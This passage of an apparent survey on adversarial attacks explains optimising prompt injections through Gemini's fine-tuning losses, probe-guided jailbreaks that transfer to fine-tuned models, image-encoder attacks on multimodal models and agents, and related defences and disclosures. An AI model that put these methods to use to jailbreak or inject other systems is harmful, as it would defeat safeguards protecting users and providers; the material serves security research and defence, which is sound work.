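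The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing, and proposed two main defences. Providers could watch for long runs of nearly identical queries, or train models to refuse comparisons that would help an attacker. GPT-4o mini already refused such comparisons in the jailbreak tests, which left the attacker with no signal, but it answered them for prompt injections.

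## Training losses returned by Gemini's fine-tuning service

A provider can remove log probabilities from its chat service and still return much the same numbers through another service. Google did this until April 2025 by returning training losses from its Gemini fine-tuning service. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used that service to optimise prompt injections against two Gemini models. Their attacker can send ordinary queries and has a developer account, which most providers let anyone open, but has no access to weights or log probabilities.

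### Why the service reports a loss

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, such as help-desk questions paired with good answers. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, so the customer never receives the weights. The customer can choose some settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step.

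After each step, the service reports the loss, which developers need in order to tell whether training is working. For a language model, the usual loss on an example with input x and output y is −log p(y | x), the same quantity that GCG minimises. An attacker can therefore upload a candidate prompt as x and the desired output as y, and read the loss from the training report. This works for any output the attacker chooses, however unlikely, without logit bias or a limit of 20 tokens.

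Ordinary training changes the weights at each step, so the loss on the hundredth example describes a model that has already trained on the previous 99. The attacker avoids this by setting the learning rate so low that the weights hardly move and every loss is effectively that of the original model. Gemini's service accepted any rate above about 10⁻⁴⁵, and Labunets and colleagues got identical losses at every rate they tried between that and about 10⁻¹³.

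### What the reported number measures

Google did not document how it computed the loss, so Labunets and colleagues compared it with true log probabilities from Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. Vertex AI reported the average log probability of responses the model had generated itself. The researchers had to assume that Vertex AI and the fine-tuning service ran the same model. An attacker can't use these log probabilities to guide a search, because the attacker's target is a response the model would not normally give.

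They compared the two numbers on three prompts while making the response longer and longer. For each prompt, the gap between the loss and the negative log probability stayed nearly constant, but it differed from one prompt to another. This suggests that

loss = K(x) − log p(y | x)

where K depends on the input and not on the output. Labunets and colleagues do not know what K is. They suggest that the loss may also cover the model's predictions of the input, and perhaps some hidden tokens. K can be large. In one of their examples, the prompt asks the model to repeat three words and the training output is those three words. The loss was 16.08, although the model must have found that output very likely.

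K matters because the attacker compares different inputs. Suppose one candidate has a negative log probability of 8 and a K of 22, and another has 9 and 20. The first is the better attack, but the service reports a loss of 30 for it and 29 for the second, so the attacker picks the second.

Two experiments tested how serious this is. In the first, Labunets and colleagues measured how well the loss tracked the log probability of responses to ten open-ended questions. The correlation approached 1 as responses grew longer. This result is weaker evidence for prompt injection, because long responses have large total log probabilities that outweigh K, while many prompt injections aim for a short output.

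The second experiment was closer to what an attacker does. The researchers took three trivia questions with short answers, such as the breed of Scooby Doo, and made ten versions of each by adding a random token. They picked the version with the lowest training loss and checked where it ranked by true log probability. In 100 repetitions per question, that version was usually among the top few, though not always first. This is accurate enough for a search to make progress, since each choice only has to be better than average.

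### Putting the losses back in order

The service also shuffled the examples before training on them. Each job took minutes, so the attacker wanted to measure 1,000 candidates in one job, but because of the shuffling, the attacker then had to work out which loss belonged to which candidate.

Labunets and colleagues discovered the shuffling by uploading one example once, a second twice and a third three times. The service returned one loss value once, another twice and another three times, but not in upload order. Further tests showed that it shuffled all datasets of the same size the same way, presumably because it used a fixed random seed. An attacker who works out the order once can therefore reuse it for every later dataset of that size.

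To match each loss to its example, the researchers uploaded a dataset whose losses they could rank in advance. Every example had the same prompt, and each successive output replaced more of the model's own answer with junk. In the three-word example, this raised the loss from 16 to 42, then 57, then 76. Sorting the reported losses from low to high shows which example each one came from.

The method makes errors when an added piece of junk happens to lower the loss. For datasets of 1,000 examples, it misplaced about 7% of positions and kept about 90% of pairs in the right order. Labunets and colleagues accepted these errors because the method takes only one job and the losses are already noisy. They also describe an exact method, which they call inefficient. By their formula, it would take about ten jobs, and an attacker would need to run them only once, so a real attacker could easily use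 it.

### The search

The attacker starts with a handwritten instruction hidden in a document, for example a code comment telling the model to give a false answer about what the code does. The search adds 20 tokens before the instruction and 20 after it. Each iteration uses two fine-tuning jobs:

1. Try 25 random tokens at each of the 40 positions, and choose the position with the lowest average loss.
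2. Try about 1,000 random tokens at that position, and keep the best one if it improves on the current text.

The search runs for 45 iterations, or 90 jobs, and restarts after every 15 iterations. After each iteration, the attacker also sends the current text to the model as an ordinary query to see whether the injection works. At the end, the attacker keeps the text that worked most often.

The fine-tuning service accepted only plain pairs of text, so Labunets and colleagues had to manually add the markers that separate conversation turns. They found these markers in Gemma 2, an open Google model that shares Gemini's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens).

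This search resembles GCG without the gradient, since it draws candidates at random and compares their losses. The attacker may lose little by doing without the gradient. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking defences against prompt injection, compared gradient-guided and random candidates over 500 iterations, with 512 candidates per iteration and exact losses for both methods. Gradient guidance gave no significant advantage when averaged over repeated runs. The paper attributes this to the loss it used, which is hard to optimise with gradients, so the result may not hold for other models and objectives.

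### Results on two Gemini models

Labunets and colleagues tested the attack on 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta. GPT-4o judged the answers, using stricter questions than the benchmark's own. The target had to give the attacker's answer without mentioning the hidden instruction, because a remark about it would warn the user. The researchers sent each text 20 times and averaged the results:

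| What surrounds the hidden instruction | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Tokens from the search, with random numbers in place of losses | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Tokens from the search, with real losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model, a little over half of the total gain. An attacker could get the rest without access to fine-tuning.

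The random version probably did so well partly because of how the researchers ran the test. For each injection, they counted the success rate of the best text from all 45 iterations, while the unaltered instruction had only one chance. For 15 of the 40 injections, they also started the search with a phrase telling the model to follow a new instruction, which the unaltered version lacked. The random and real searches both had these advantages, so the comparison between them is fair.

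Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Attempts to send the user to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. Misleading the model about a piece of code worked 40% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 80% on 1.0 Pro. Attacks in every other category succeeded more than 60% of the time on both models.

The attack was cheap but slow. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning, so the attacker paid only for the test queries, which cost at most 18 cents per injection and under $10 for the whole study. Each fine-tuning job took about 10 minutes on 1.0 Pro and up to 40 minutes on 1.5 Flash, so an injection took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and up to 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. An attacker could run several searches at once, although jobs from a single account slowed each other down.

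Labunets and colleagues contrast their 90 calls per injection with Google's own tests of Gemini 1.5, which used 15 million queries and succeeded at most 9% of the time. The comparison overstates the advantage of their method because Google was looking for one text that would work in many situations, while they optimised a separate text for each. Their 90 calls also carried about 90,000 candidate prompts.

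### Transfer between Gemini versions

The researchers then tried the finished texts on other Gemini models. The table shows success rates at the models' default settings:

| Made on | Tested on | Unaltered | Random numbers | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
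| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

The attacks transferred with high success rates, as Labunets and colleagues report, but texts made with random numbers transferred almost as well in four of the six cases. The losses gave a clear advantage only to texts made on 1.0 Pro and tested on the two 1.5 models, though with sampling randomness set to zero, texts made on 1.5 Flash also did 7.5 points better than random ones on 1.0 Pro. Much of what the search gained from the losses therefore seems specific to the model that produced them.

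Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most vulnerable model in the table, even to unaltered injections. Labunets and colleagues suggest that it follows instructions better in general, including injected ones. But in Google's tests, described in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), attacks based mainly on random tokens worked noticeably less well on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash. Both results may be right, because those attacks had to make the model email a user's secrets to the attacker, which is probably harder than getting it to give a wrong answer. In the same tests, attacks that used role-play and similar scenarios worked better on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash.

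### Google's fix and what it costs developers

Labunets and colleagues reported the attack to Google on 18 November 2024. When Android Authority covered the research in March 2025, Google did not address the technique directly and pointed to its existing safeguards. In early April, Google raised the service's minimum learning rate from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³ and its minimum batch size from one to four. Google describes the first change as "capping the learning rate", although it raised the minimum and did not set a maximum.

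With a learning rate of 10⁻³, the job actually trains the copy. The attacker's candidates are nearly identical and all have the same target output, so the copy should soon learn to give that output for any candidate. A low loss late in the job is then weak evidence that the candidate would work on the original model.

Averaging over a batch hides the losses of individual candidates. If four candidates in a batch have losses of 27, 28, 30 and 35, the service might report only their average, 30, so the attacker can't tell that one of them scored 27, or which one.

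Google could also have shuffled the data differently for every job, but Labunets and colleagues argue that this would not stop the attack. An attacker could upload candidates one at a time, or include each candidate a different number of times and recognise it by how often its loss appears. Either method would slow the attack considerably. With the second method, for example, an attacker could tell only 44 candidates apart in a job of 1,000 examples, because 44 candidates already require 1 + 2 + … + 44 = 990 examples.

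Providers could also scan the uploaded data. They already check it for harmful content and well-known injection phrases, though earlier research evaded such checks by encoding the text. Few honest developers would upload 1,000 near-copies of one prompt and choose a learning rate that changes nothing, so it is hard to accept the claim by Labunets and colleagues that jobs with these settings look the same as honest ones. A provider could at least check for jobs this obvious, though an attacker could try to disguise them.

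The fix restricts honest developers. Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial* for the same service used a batch size of 2, which the new rules forbid, and a learning rate of 0.001, now the lowest value allowed. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that training remains stable down to a batch size of one. Small batches did as well as or better than larger ones for the same amount of computation, and training with them was less sensitive to the other settings. Low learning rates also have legitimate uses, because they often make training more stable and the best rate varies with the size of the dataset.

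Labunets and colleagues see a basic conflict between usefulness and security, because attackers can use the same metrics and controls that make fine-tuning useful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a structural dilemma and says Google's fix undermines usability. Neither work measures how much worse fine-tuned models became after the fix.

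The conflict between developers' needs and security may be narrower than the researchers suggest. A developer mostly needs to see how the loss changes over many examples, while this attack needs the loss of each example on an unchanged model. A learning rate of 10⁻⁴⁵ has no practical use in training. Google's minimum is ten orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹³, the highest rate at which the researchers found the losses unaffected. A lower minimum might have protected the service just as well, but confirming this would require measuring the rate at which the losses stop being useful to an attacker.

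### Fine-tuning services since the fix

The attack may have been possible on other services, but Labunets and colleagues demonstrated it only on Gemini, and their paper's reviewers listed this as a concern. OpenAI's service had accepted a learning-rate multiplier (a factor applied to a rate the provider chooses) as low as 10⁻³¹. Around January 2025, while the researchers were testing the attack on GPT-4 models, OpenAI raised the minimum to 10⁻⁵. The researchers had not yet reported anything to OpenAI and do not know why it made the change. In April 2025, OpenAI still allowed a batch size of one and let customers set the random seed. Amazon, which offered fine-tuning of an Anthropic model, allowed no learning-rate setting below 0.1.

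Later research on fine-tuning services has mostly studied attacks that use training to weaken the fine-tuned copy's safeguards, for instance with harmful examples written in a cipher. Every attack on such services that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reviews is of this kind except the attack on Gemini, which uses the service to measure the original model.

The service that Labunets and colleagues attacked soon had no models left to fine-tune. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the last one was Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, which Google deprecated in May 2025. Google said it planned to bring the feature back and kept offering it through its cloud platform.

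That platform still reports losses. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an example for Gemini 3.5 Flash and lists the loss at each training step among the metrics for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Customers can set a learning-rate multiplier but not the batch size. Whether an attacker could use these losses depends on the lowest multiplier customers can set and the batch size Google chooses, neither of which the guide gives.

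OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* page says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and that active customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. The page does not present this as a security measure.

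## Private models built on public weights

Google keeps Gemini's weights secret, so an attacker has to study the model from outside. Many other companies start from weights that anyone can download, because training a large model from scratch costs too much. A company might take an open chat model such as Meta's Llama 3, fine-tune it on its own data and sell access to the result. The finished weights are private, but they differ only slightly from the public ones. A product can also include a public model as one component. For example, many chatbots that accept pictures use a published image encoder. This is a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use.

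Either way, the attacker has white-box access to part of the target or to a closely related model, but little or no access to the rest of the target.

### Jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies jailbreaks on fine-tuned models. (This is a different group from the Tan and colleagues who ran GCG on newer models.) The attacker has the base model's weights and knows the target was fine-tuned from it, but does not know the fine-tuning data or settings. The attacker sends the target nothing until the jailbreak is ready.

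The researchers fine-tuned eight open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights each, whose makers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. They used five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The fine-tuning was light, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate, and the resulting models still refused nearly every harmful request sent without an attack.

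Tan and colleagues ran GCG on each base model and tried the resulting suffixes on all the fine-tuned models. The suffixes worked best on models fine-tuned from the base they were generated on, probably because light fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the base model still closely approximates them.

GCG suffixes succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama-3-8B, but on only 12.4% of requests to the models fine-tuned from it.

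### Predicting which jailbreaks will transfer

The researchers asked whether the base model's internal state shows in advance which prompts will survive fine-tuning. When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a hidden state h, a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads this list. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts that the prompt will transfer if

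w · h + b > 0

The attacker trains the probes as follows:

1. Run GCG on the base model for 400 harmful requests.
2. Fine-tune several copies of the base model on different tasks. These are the helper models.
3. Label each prompt by whether it works on both the base model and a given helper.
4. Record the base model's hidden states for each prompt, and fit one probe per layer and helper to separate the two groups.

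Tan and colleagues tested the probes on a fine-tuned model that was not used to train them. For models derived from Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose with layer depth and stayed around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer on. Accuracy held up even when the tested model was trained on mathematics and none of the helper models were.

The labels leave some doubt about what the probes detect. The paper describes the inputs as prompts that already jailbreak the base model, but the labelling formula checks again whether they do, and GCG succeeded on only 45% of requests to Llama-2-7B. If the examples included failed prompts, a probe could score well partly by recognising prompts that fail on every model.

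### Steering towards transfer

A probe's weights also give a direction in the space of hidden states, and a prompt that moves further along it looks more likely to transfer. The attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), searches for suffixes that move the state as far as possible. It scores a suffix s for a request x by

[h(x + s) − h(x)] · (u₀ + λ · ū)

Here u₀ is the direction that separates successful from failed jailbreaks on the base model, ū is the average of the helpers' transfer directions, and λ sets how much transfer counts. The attack averages this score over the layers whose probes are accurate enough.

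For example, suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, with u₀ = (1, 0), ū = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.8. One suffix shifts the state by (3, 0) and another by (2, 3). The first scores higher on the base model alone, 3 to 2, but its transfer term is only 1.8, compared with 3.6 for the second. With the transfer terms weighted by λ, the total scores are 4.44 and 4.88, so the attacker prefers the second suffix.

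The search does not need gradients. It maintains a population of suffixes, starting from handwritten or generic jailbreak phrases. In each round, it keeps the best ones and changes the others by replacing, inserting, deleting or moving words.

Generating one prompt takes about three minutes, compared with ten for GCG. This excludes the preparation, which includes generating 400 prompts with GCG. At ten minutes each, those would take almost three days on one machine. The attacker also needs helper models. Fine-tuning one took the researchers about 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, but an attacker can often download models that others have made from the same base model.

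### Results by access

The table shows average success rates on the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. A prompt developed on the base model counts as a success only if it works on both the base and the target. AutoDAN is an older attack that also uses an evolutionary search, guided by the model's loss.

| Base model | GCG on the target | GCG on the base | GCG on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna | AutoDAN on the target | PGP on the base |
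|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% | 15.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 47.0% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% | 82.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% | 89.4% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 53.6% | 67.2% |
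| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The three GCG columns best show how much access helps, because the method stays nearly the same while the attacker's model changes. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate is 34.8% with the target's weights, 12.4% with the base model's weights, and 1.4% with the weights of two other models. Across the table, an attacker with the base model reaches between a third and a little over half of the success rate achieved with the target's weights.

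The base model beats other models in all but two cases. On Llama-2-7B, the "other" pair did better, by 40.2% to 24.4%, but that pair consists of the base model and Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers fine-tuned. This attacker therefore had the base model and something like a helper. The other exception, DeepSeek-7B, has no such explanation, though the gap is under two points.

Attacks that use the base model don't always beat simpler ones. On Llama-2-13B, translating the requests into other languages succeeded 25.4% of the time without using any model, while GCG run on the base model succeeded 9.4% of the time.

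### Why PGP beat attacks on the target itself

On Llama-3-8B, PGP succeeded on 75.8% of requests without the target's weights, while GCG succeeded on 34.8% with them. PGP also differs from GCG in its objective, search and starting phrases, and it uses several helper models. An attacker with the target's weights could use all of these too, so the results do not mean that an attacker is better off with less access.

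PGP still works better when the attacker has the target's own weights. When Tan and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B and tested it on the same model, it succeeded on 96% of requests, about 20 points more than on the fine-tuned versions. On the Llama-2-7B family, letting the attacker query the target and use its answers to train the probes raised PGP's average success rate from 69.6% to 79.4%.

Much of PGP's lead over GCG comes from its search method. A version of PGP that used GCG's gradient-guided search averaged 56.6% on the Llama-2-7B family, 13 points below the version with evolutionary search and 9 points above GCG run on the target. PGP's lead also depends on which attack it is compared with and which harmful requests are tested. AutoDAN, using the target's weights, beat PGP on four of the eight families. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, GCG run on the target reached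 70.0% for the Llama-3-8B family, while PGP reached 67.0%.

The contribution of the transfer directions is less clear. On one Llama-2-7B target, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with one helper model and 67% with three. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased success from 56% to 66%, but the researchers report no run with λ at zero, which would have shown how well the attack works without the transfer directions.

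The choice of probe also mattered. Predicting transfer accurately was evidently not enough to find a good direction for causing it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account. Logistic regression, another linear method, predicted transfer almost as accurately as the standard probe (75.3% against 77.4%), but attacks using its direction succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard probe. Two non-linear probes were more accurate than either, but attacks based on them almost never worked.

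The success rates may be somewhat too high. Two people read 50 answers that the automatic judge had counted as successes on a Llama-2-7B target. They found specific harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13, although the judge's instructions exclude vague answers. If the same share of all successes on that target were removed, its success rate would fall from 69% to about 51%.

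### Other kinds of fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Tan and colleagues also tested PGP on models that had undergone other changes:

| Change to the model | Success rates across the eight families |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62–83% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights | 66–85% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | 54–76% |
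| Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory | 57–86% |
| A watermark that biases word choice so the operator can recognise the output | 64–85% |

Only reinforcement learning lowered the attack's success rate in every family, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The attack also succeeded 73–85% of the time on models with about a billion weights and 52–64% of the time on two models with 70 billion. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models only with LoRA, which changes a model only slightly, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give different results.

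None of these tests covers a company that retrains a base model heavily over months. The researchers varied the learning rate and the number of passes on one Llama-2-7B target and found little effect, but work on image classifiers suggests the extent of retraining can matter a lot. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers on top of 21 public networks and compared about 20,000 pairs of stand-in and target. Attacks made on stand-ins from the same public network worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the target's developer had trained only the final layers. They worked much less well when the developer had retrained all the weights.

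Adding safety training to the fine-tuning helped only a little against PGP. On the Llama-3-8B family, mixing in 1,000 examples of refusals lowered the attack's success rate from 75.8% to 68.0%. Circuit breakers, a method that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, lowered it to 61.6%. A filter for improbable text caught nothing because PGP's suffixes read naturally.

### Rescaling the base model before fine-tuning

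Tan and colleagues propose a defence, PGP-Guard, for the company that does the fine-tuning. Before training, the company secretly rewrites the base model's weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged. The rewrite has two parts. One shuffles the order of the units inside each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The other rescales paired matrices in the attention blocks, which compare tokens with one another. If Q and K are two such matrices and A is a random scaling,

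(QA)(KA⁻¹)ᵀ = QKᵀ

so the scaling cancels out. The company then fine-tunes the rewritten model as usual and keeps the shuffle and scaling secret as a key.

The defence cut PGP's average success rate from 75.8% to 28.0% on the Llama-3-8B family, and to between 16.4% and 33.8% across all eight families. It had little effect on performance in the tasks the researchers checked. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without. The share of answers containing valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other. "Valid" here means only that the code can be parsed, not that it works correctly.

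The researchers attribute the protection to a changed internal representation that the attacker cannot see. This explanation is doubtful. Both changes cancel out inside the block where the company makes them, so the probes read the same hidden states between layers as before. Shuffling should have no effect after fine-tuning either, because training a shuffled network gives a shuffled copy of the same result.

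Rescaling, however, changes how training proceeds. Suppose two weights, 2 and 3, affect the model only through their product, 6. Rescaling them to 20 and 0.3 keeps the product the same. If a training step then adds 0.01 to each weight, the original pair gives 6.05 and the rescaled pair gives 6.20, so the same step moves the model about four times as far. The defence may therefore work because fine-tuning moves the rescaled model further from its base. If so, the secrecy of the key might matter less than the size of the scaling. Testing an attacker who has the key would help settle this, but the researchers report only tests with guessed keys. Over ten random guesses, the best results on three families averaged 29.9%, four or five points above the success rates without guessing. Each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time.

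A company that uses the defence also has to keep the defended weights private. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained these weights could work out an approximate key. An attacker with both the base and the defended weights could also attack models part-way between the two.

### Attacks through a public image encoder

When a product contains a public model as a part, the attacker can target that part alone. For an image encoder E, this means altering a picture x until the encoder's output resembles its output for a different picture t:

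maximise cos(E(x + δ), E(t)) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for an altered picture of a panda as for a picture of a dog, the language model that receives those numbers has no information showing that the picture is of a panda. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the language model.

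Arakelyan and colleagues tested a version for classifiers that only pushes the model's output away from its output for the original image. It came close to matching white-box attacks and beat nearly all the attacks they ran through stand-in models. It also beat a black-box attack, but they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, and they write that such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

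They also conclude that having the public network's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing every detail of the target's training without having the weights. But both attackers in their test started from the same public network, so the result instead shows that knowing the training details adds little once the attacker has the network.

Published models that read both text and images often share encoders. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use a version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released, while BLIP-2 and InternVL3 use others. Attacks succeed much more often when the target uses the encoder they were designed for. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests an attack that uses altered images to make AI agents exceed a price limit. It reports preliminary success rates of 82% against the CLIP encoder the attack was designed for, 52% against EVA-CLIP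 (a closely related encoder), 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT.

Makers of commercial models seldom say which encoder they use, so attackers optimise against several public ones at once, hoping that a change that fools all of them will also fool an unknown one. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, images optimised against one open model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which of two models was used. Images optimised against both succeeded 41% of the time, and adding more models raised the rate only to 45%.

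Newer attacks succeed much more often against current models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success rates of 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with at most 36% for earlier attacks. Using one set of five public models as stand-ins, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It could change each colour value by up to 16/255, four times as much as in the robin example.

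Strictly, these are black-box attacks, because the attacker knows nothing specific about the target. On the three models where they already succeed at least 98% of the time, knowing the exact encoder would add at most two percentage points. On the GPT-6 models, it might still help considerably. Adding two stand-ins of a different type from CLIP raised success on those models by 7 to 14 points, so the choice of stand-in matters.

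Changing what a model sees in an image is easier than making it comply with a harmful request. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. But *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that jailbreak images made on a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, hardly transferred. GPT-5 complied with 26% of requests with the image and 24% without any attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% with the image and 30% without. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models. Another likely reason is that a jailbreak has to change what the language model does with the picture, and the attacker has no public copy of that language model.

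Few studies test the case in between, where the attacker knows one component exactly and nothing else. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in models that combine text with images, audio or video. It classes 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, only four as gray-box and the rest as mixed.

### A cheque reader with one known part

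A known component is harder to exploit when an unknown one processes the input first. In *Keep on Swimming*, Collado and Stangl (2024) built a cheque reader from two models. The first finds and crops the handwritten amount in a photograph of a cheque, and the second reads the digits. The attacker wants the system to read a different amount, such as 100.00 instead of 79.12.

The first model crops the picture, and the second reads the digits in the crop. The attacker has the weights of the second model's image encoder but not of the part that writes out the text. The attacker can send pictures to the first model and see where it crops them, but can't build a substitute for it. Small changes to the digits can shift the crop, and the second model then receives a slightly different picture, on which the attack may no longer work.

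Their method handles this by checking the cut regularly:

1. Alter the cut-out digits for a few steps, using the known encoder.
2. Paste them back into the full cheque and run the first model again.
3. If the cut has not moved, continue. If it has, take the new cut-out, with the changes made so far, and carry on from there.

The new attack succeeded on 80% of cheques. An attack that ignored the first model succeeded on 5%, although its altered digits usually came close to the desired reading when the researchers gave them directly to the second model. An existing method, which averages the attack over ten random cuts, succeeded on 25% and took more than four times as long as the new one.

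The test used only 20 cheques, so these rates represent 16, one and five successes. The advantage is too large to be luck, but the true rate could easily be 60% or 90%. The attack also depends on seeing where the first model cuts. A bank that returned only the final amount would hide this from the attacker, and Collado and Stangl did not test their method without it. They did try another attack that needs only the final amount, and it produced the desired result, but the changes to the cheque were too obvious to be useful.

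### Planning an overload from public specifications

An attacker can sometimes use facts about a component without having its weights. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that wastes the operator's computing power in systems where one model's output decides which models run next. In one example, a traffic camera sends each person it detects to a face recogniser and each car to a number-plate reader. The plate reader needs about 332 billion operations per car, and the face recogniser about 10 billion per person. An attacker who knows this and can fill the picture with false detections would therefore waste more computing power with false cars than with false people.

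Public descriptions of the models include these computation requirements, so an attacker can choose between false cars and false people without testing the system. In white-box tests, false cars multiplied the total computation by 1,254 and false people by 41, close to the ratio expected from the published figures. In a simpler version of the system the gap was smaller, but false cars still added more computation, multiplying the total by 983 compared with 336 for false people.

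Published operation counts are a poorer guide to delay. In the simpler version, false people slowed the system by a factor of 305 and false cars by a factor of 87, because the many small face-recognition jobs ran largely one after another. An attacker who used those counts to decide how to delay the system would have picked the wrong target.

An attacker who knows what to attack must still produce an image that triggers the false detections. Li and colleagues made their images using a public detector, YOLOv5m, and tested them on systems that used two related detectors. The images increased computation by a factor of 3.6 to 58, compared with 329 to 2,408 when the attacker had all the weights. On a system that sends out missing-child alerts, the transferred images made processing about a quarter faster. The five systems in these tests used untrained weights, so the figures may not apply to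 real deployments.

The obvious defences did not solve the problem on a more realistic version of the traffic system. Ignoring low-confidence detections helped little, because the attack produces high-confidence ones. Limiting the queues between models restored the system's speed, but only by discarding 96.7% of detections.

### Identifying the public model

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows which public model the target was built on. Some companies disclose this. Tan and colleagues cite Replit and Phind, which make programming tools and have publicly stated that they fine-tuned open models. Otherwise, an attacker can compare the target's answers with those of candidate base models. Tan and colleagues cite three studies of such methods and report that the methods identify the base model with over 90% accuracy.

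This figure may make the tests sound more reliable than they are. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, for related and unrelated models alike, and the attacker tries it on ten candidates, one of which is the real base. The test will probably flag the real base, but it will also flag about one of the other nine on average, so about half of all flags will be wrong. Models with a common ancestor, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, are presumably even harder to tell apart. These tests also require queries, which the attacker in *One Leak Away* otherwise doesn't make.

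If the service returns log probabilities, the attacker can instead use the model's output layer as a fingerprint, as Finlayson and colleagues described. An attacker could also use jailbreaks to identify the base model. GCG suffixes made on Llama-3-8B worked on 12.4% of requests to models fine-tuned from it, while suffixes made on the two other models worked on 1.4%. Trying 100 suffixes from each candidate should usually reveal the right base, but it requires many suspicious queries.

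PGP would be less useful for this purpose, because its prompts often work on the wrong family too. When Tan and colleagues made prompts on one base model and tested them on models fine-tuned from another, the prompts still succeeded more than 60% of the time in many combinations. Prompts made on Qwen-7B worked better on the DeepSeek-7B family than on the Qwen-7B family. Prompts made on Llama-2-13B did much worse, averaging about 37% success on other families. An attacker who guesses the base model wrongly may therefore lose little, depending on the guess. An attacker with no plausible candidate can instead train an imitation on the target's answers.

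## Stand-in models trained on the target's outputs

To train an imitation, the attacker sends the target many inputs, records the outputs, and adjusts a model of their own until it gives much the same ones. If the target returns scores, the attacker can minimise the squared errors:

minimise Σ (g(xᵢ) − sᵢ)² over the weights of g

Here g is the stand-in and sᵢ is the score the target gave to input xᵢ. If the target returns text, the attacker instead minimises the usual fine-tuning loss, −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where yᵢ is the target's answer and p is the probability the stand-in assigns to it.

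After training, the attacker has white-box access to the stand-in. This doesn't require the target's weights or its base model, although an attacker can partly recover the weights from log probabilities.

Scores make better training data than labels, because they also register changes too small to flip the label.

### Proofpoint's spam scores
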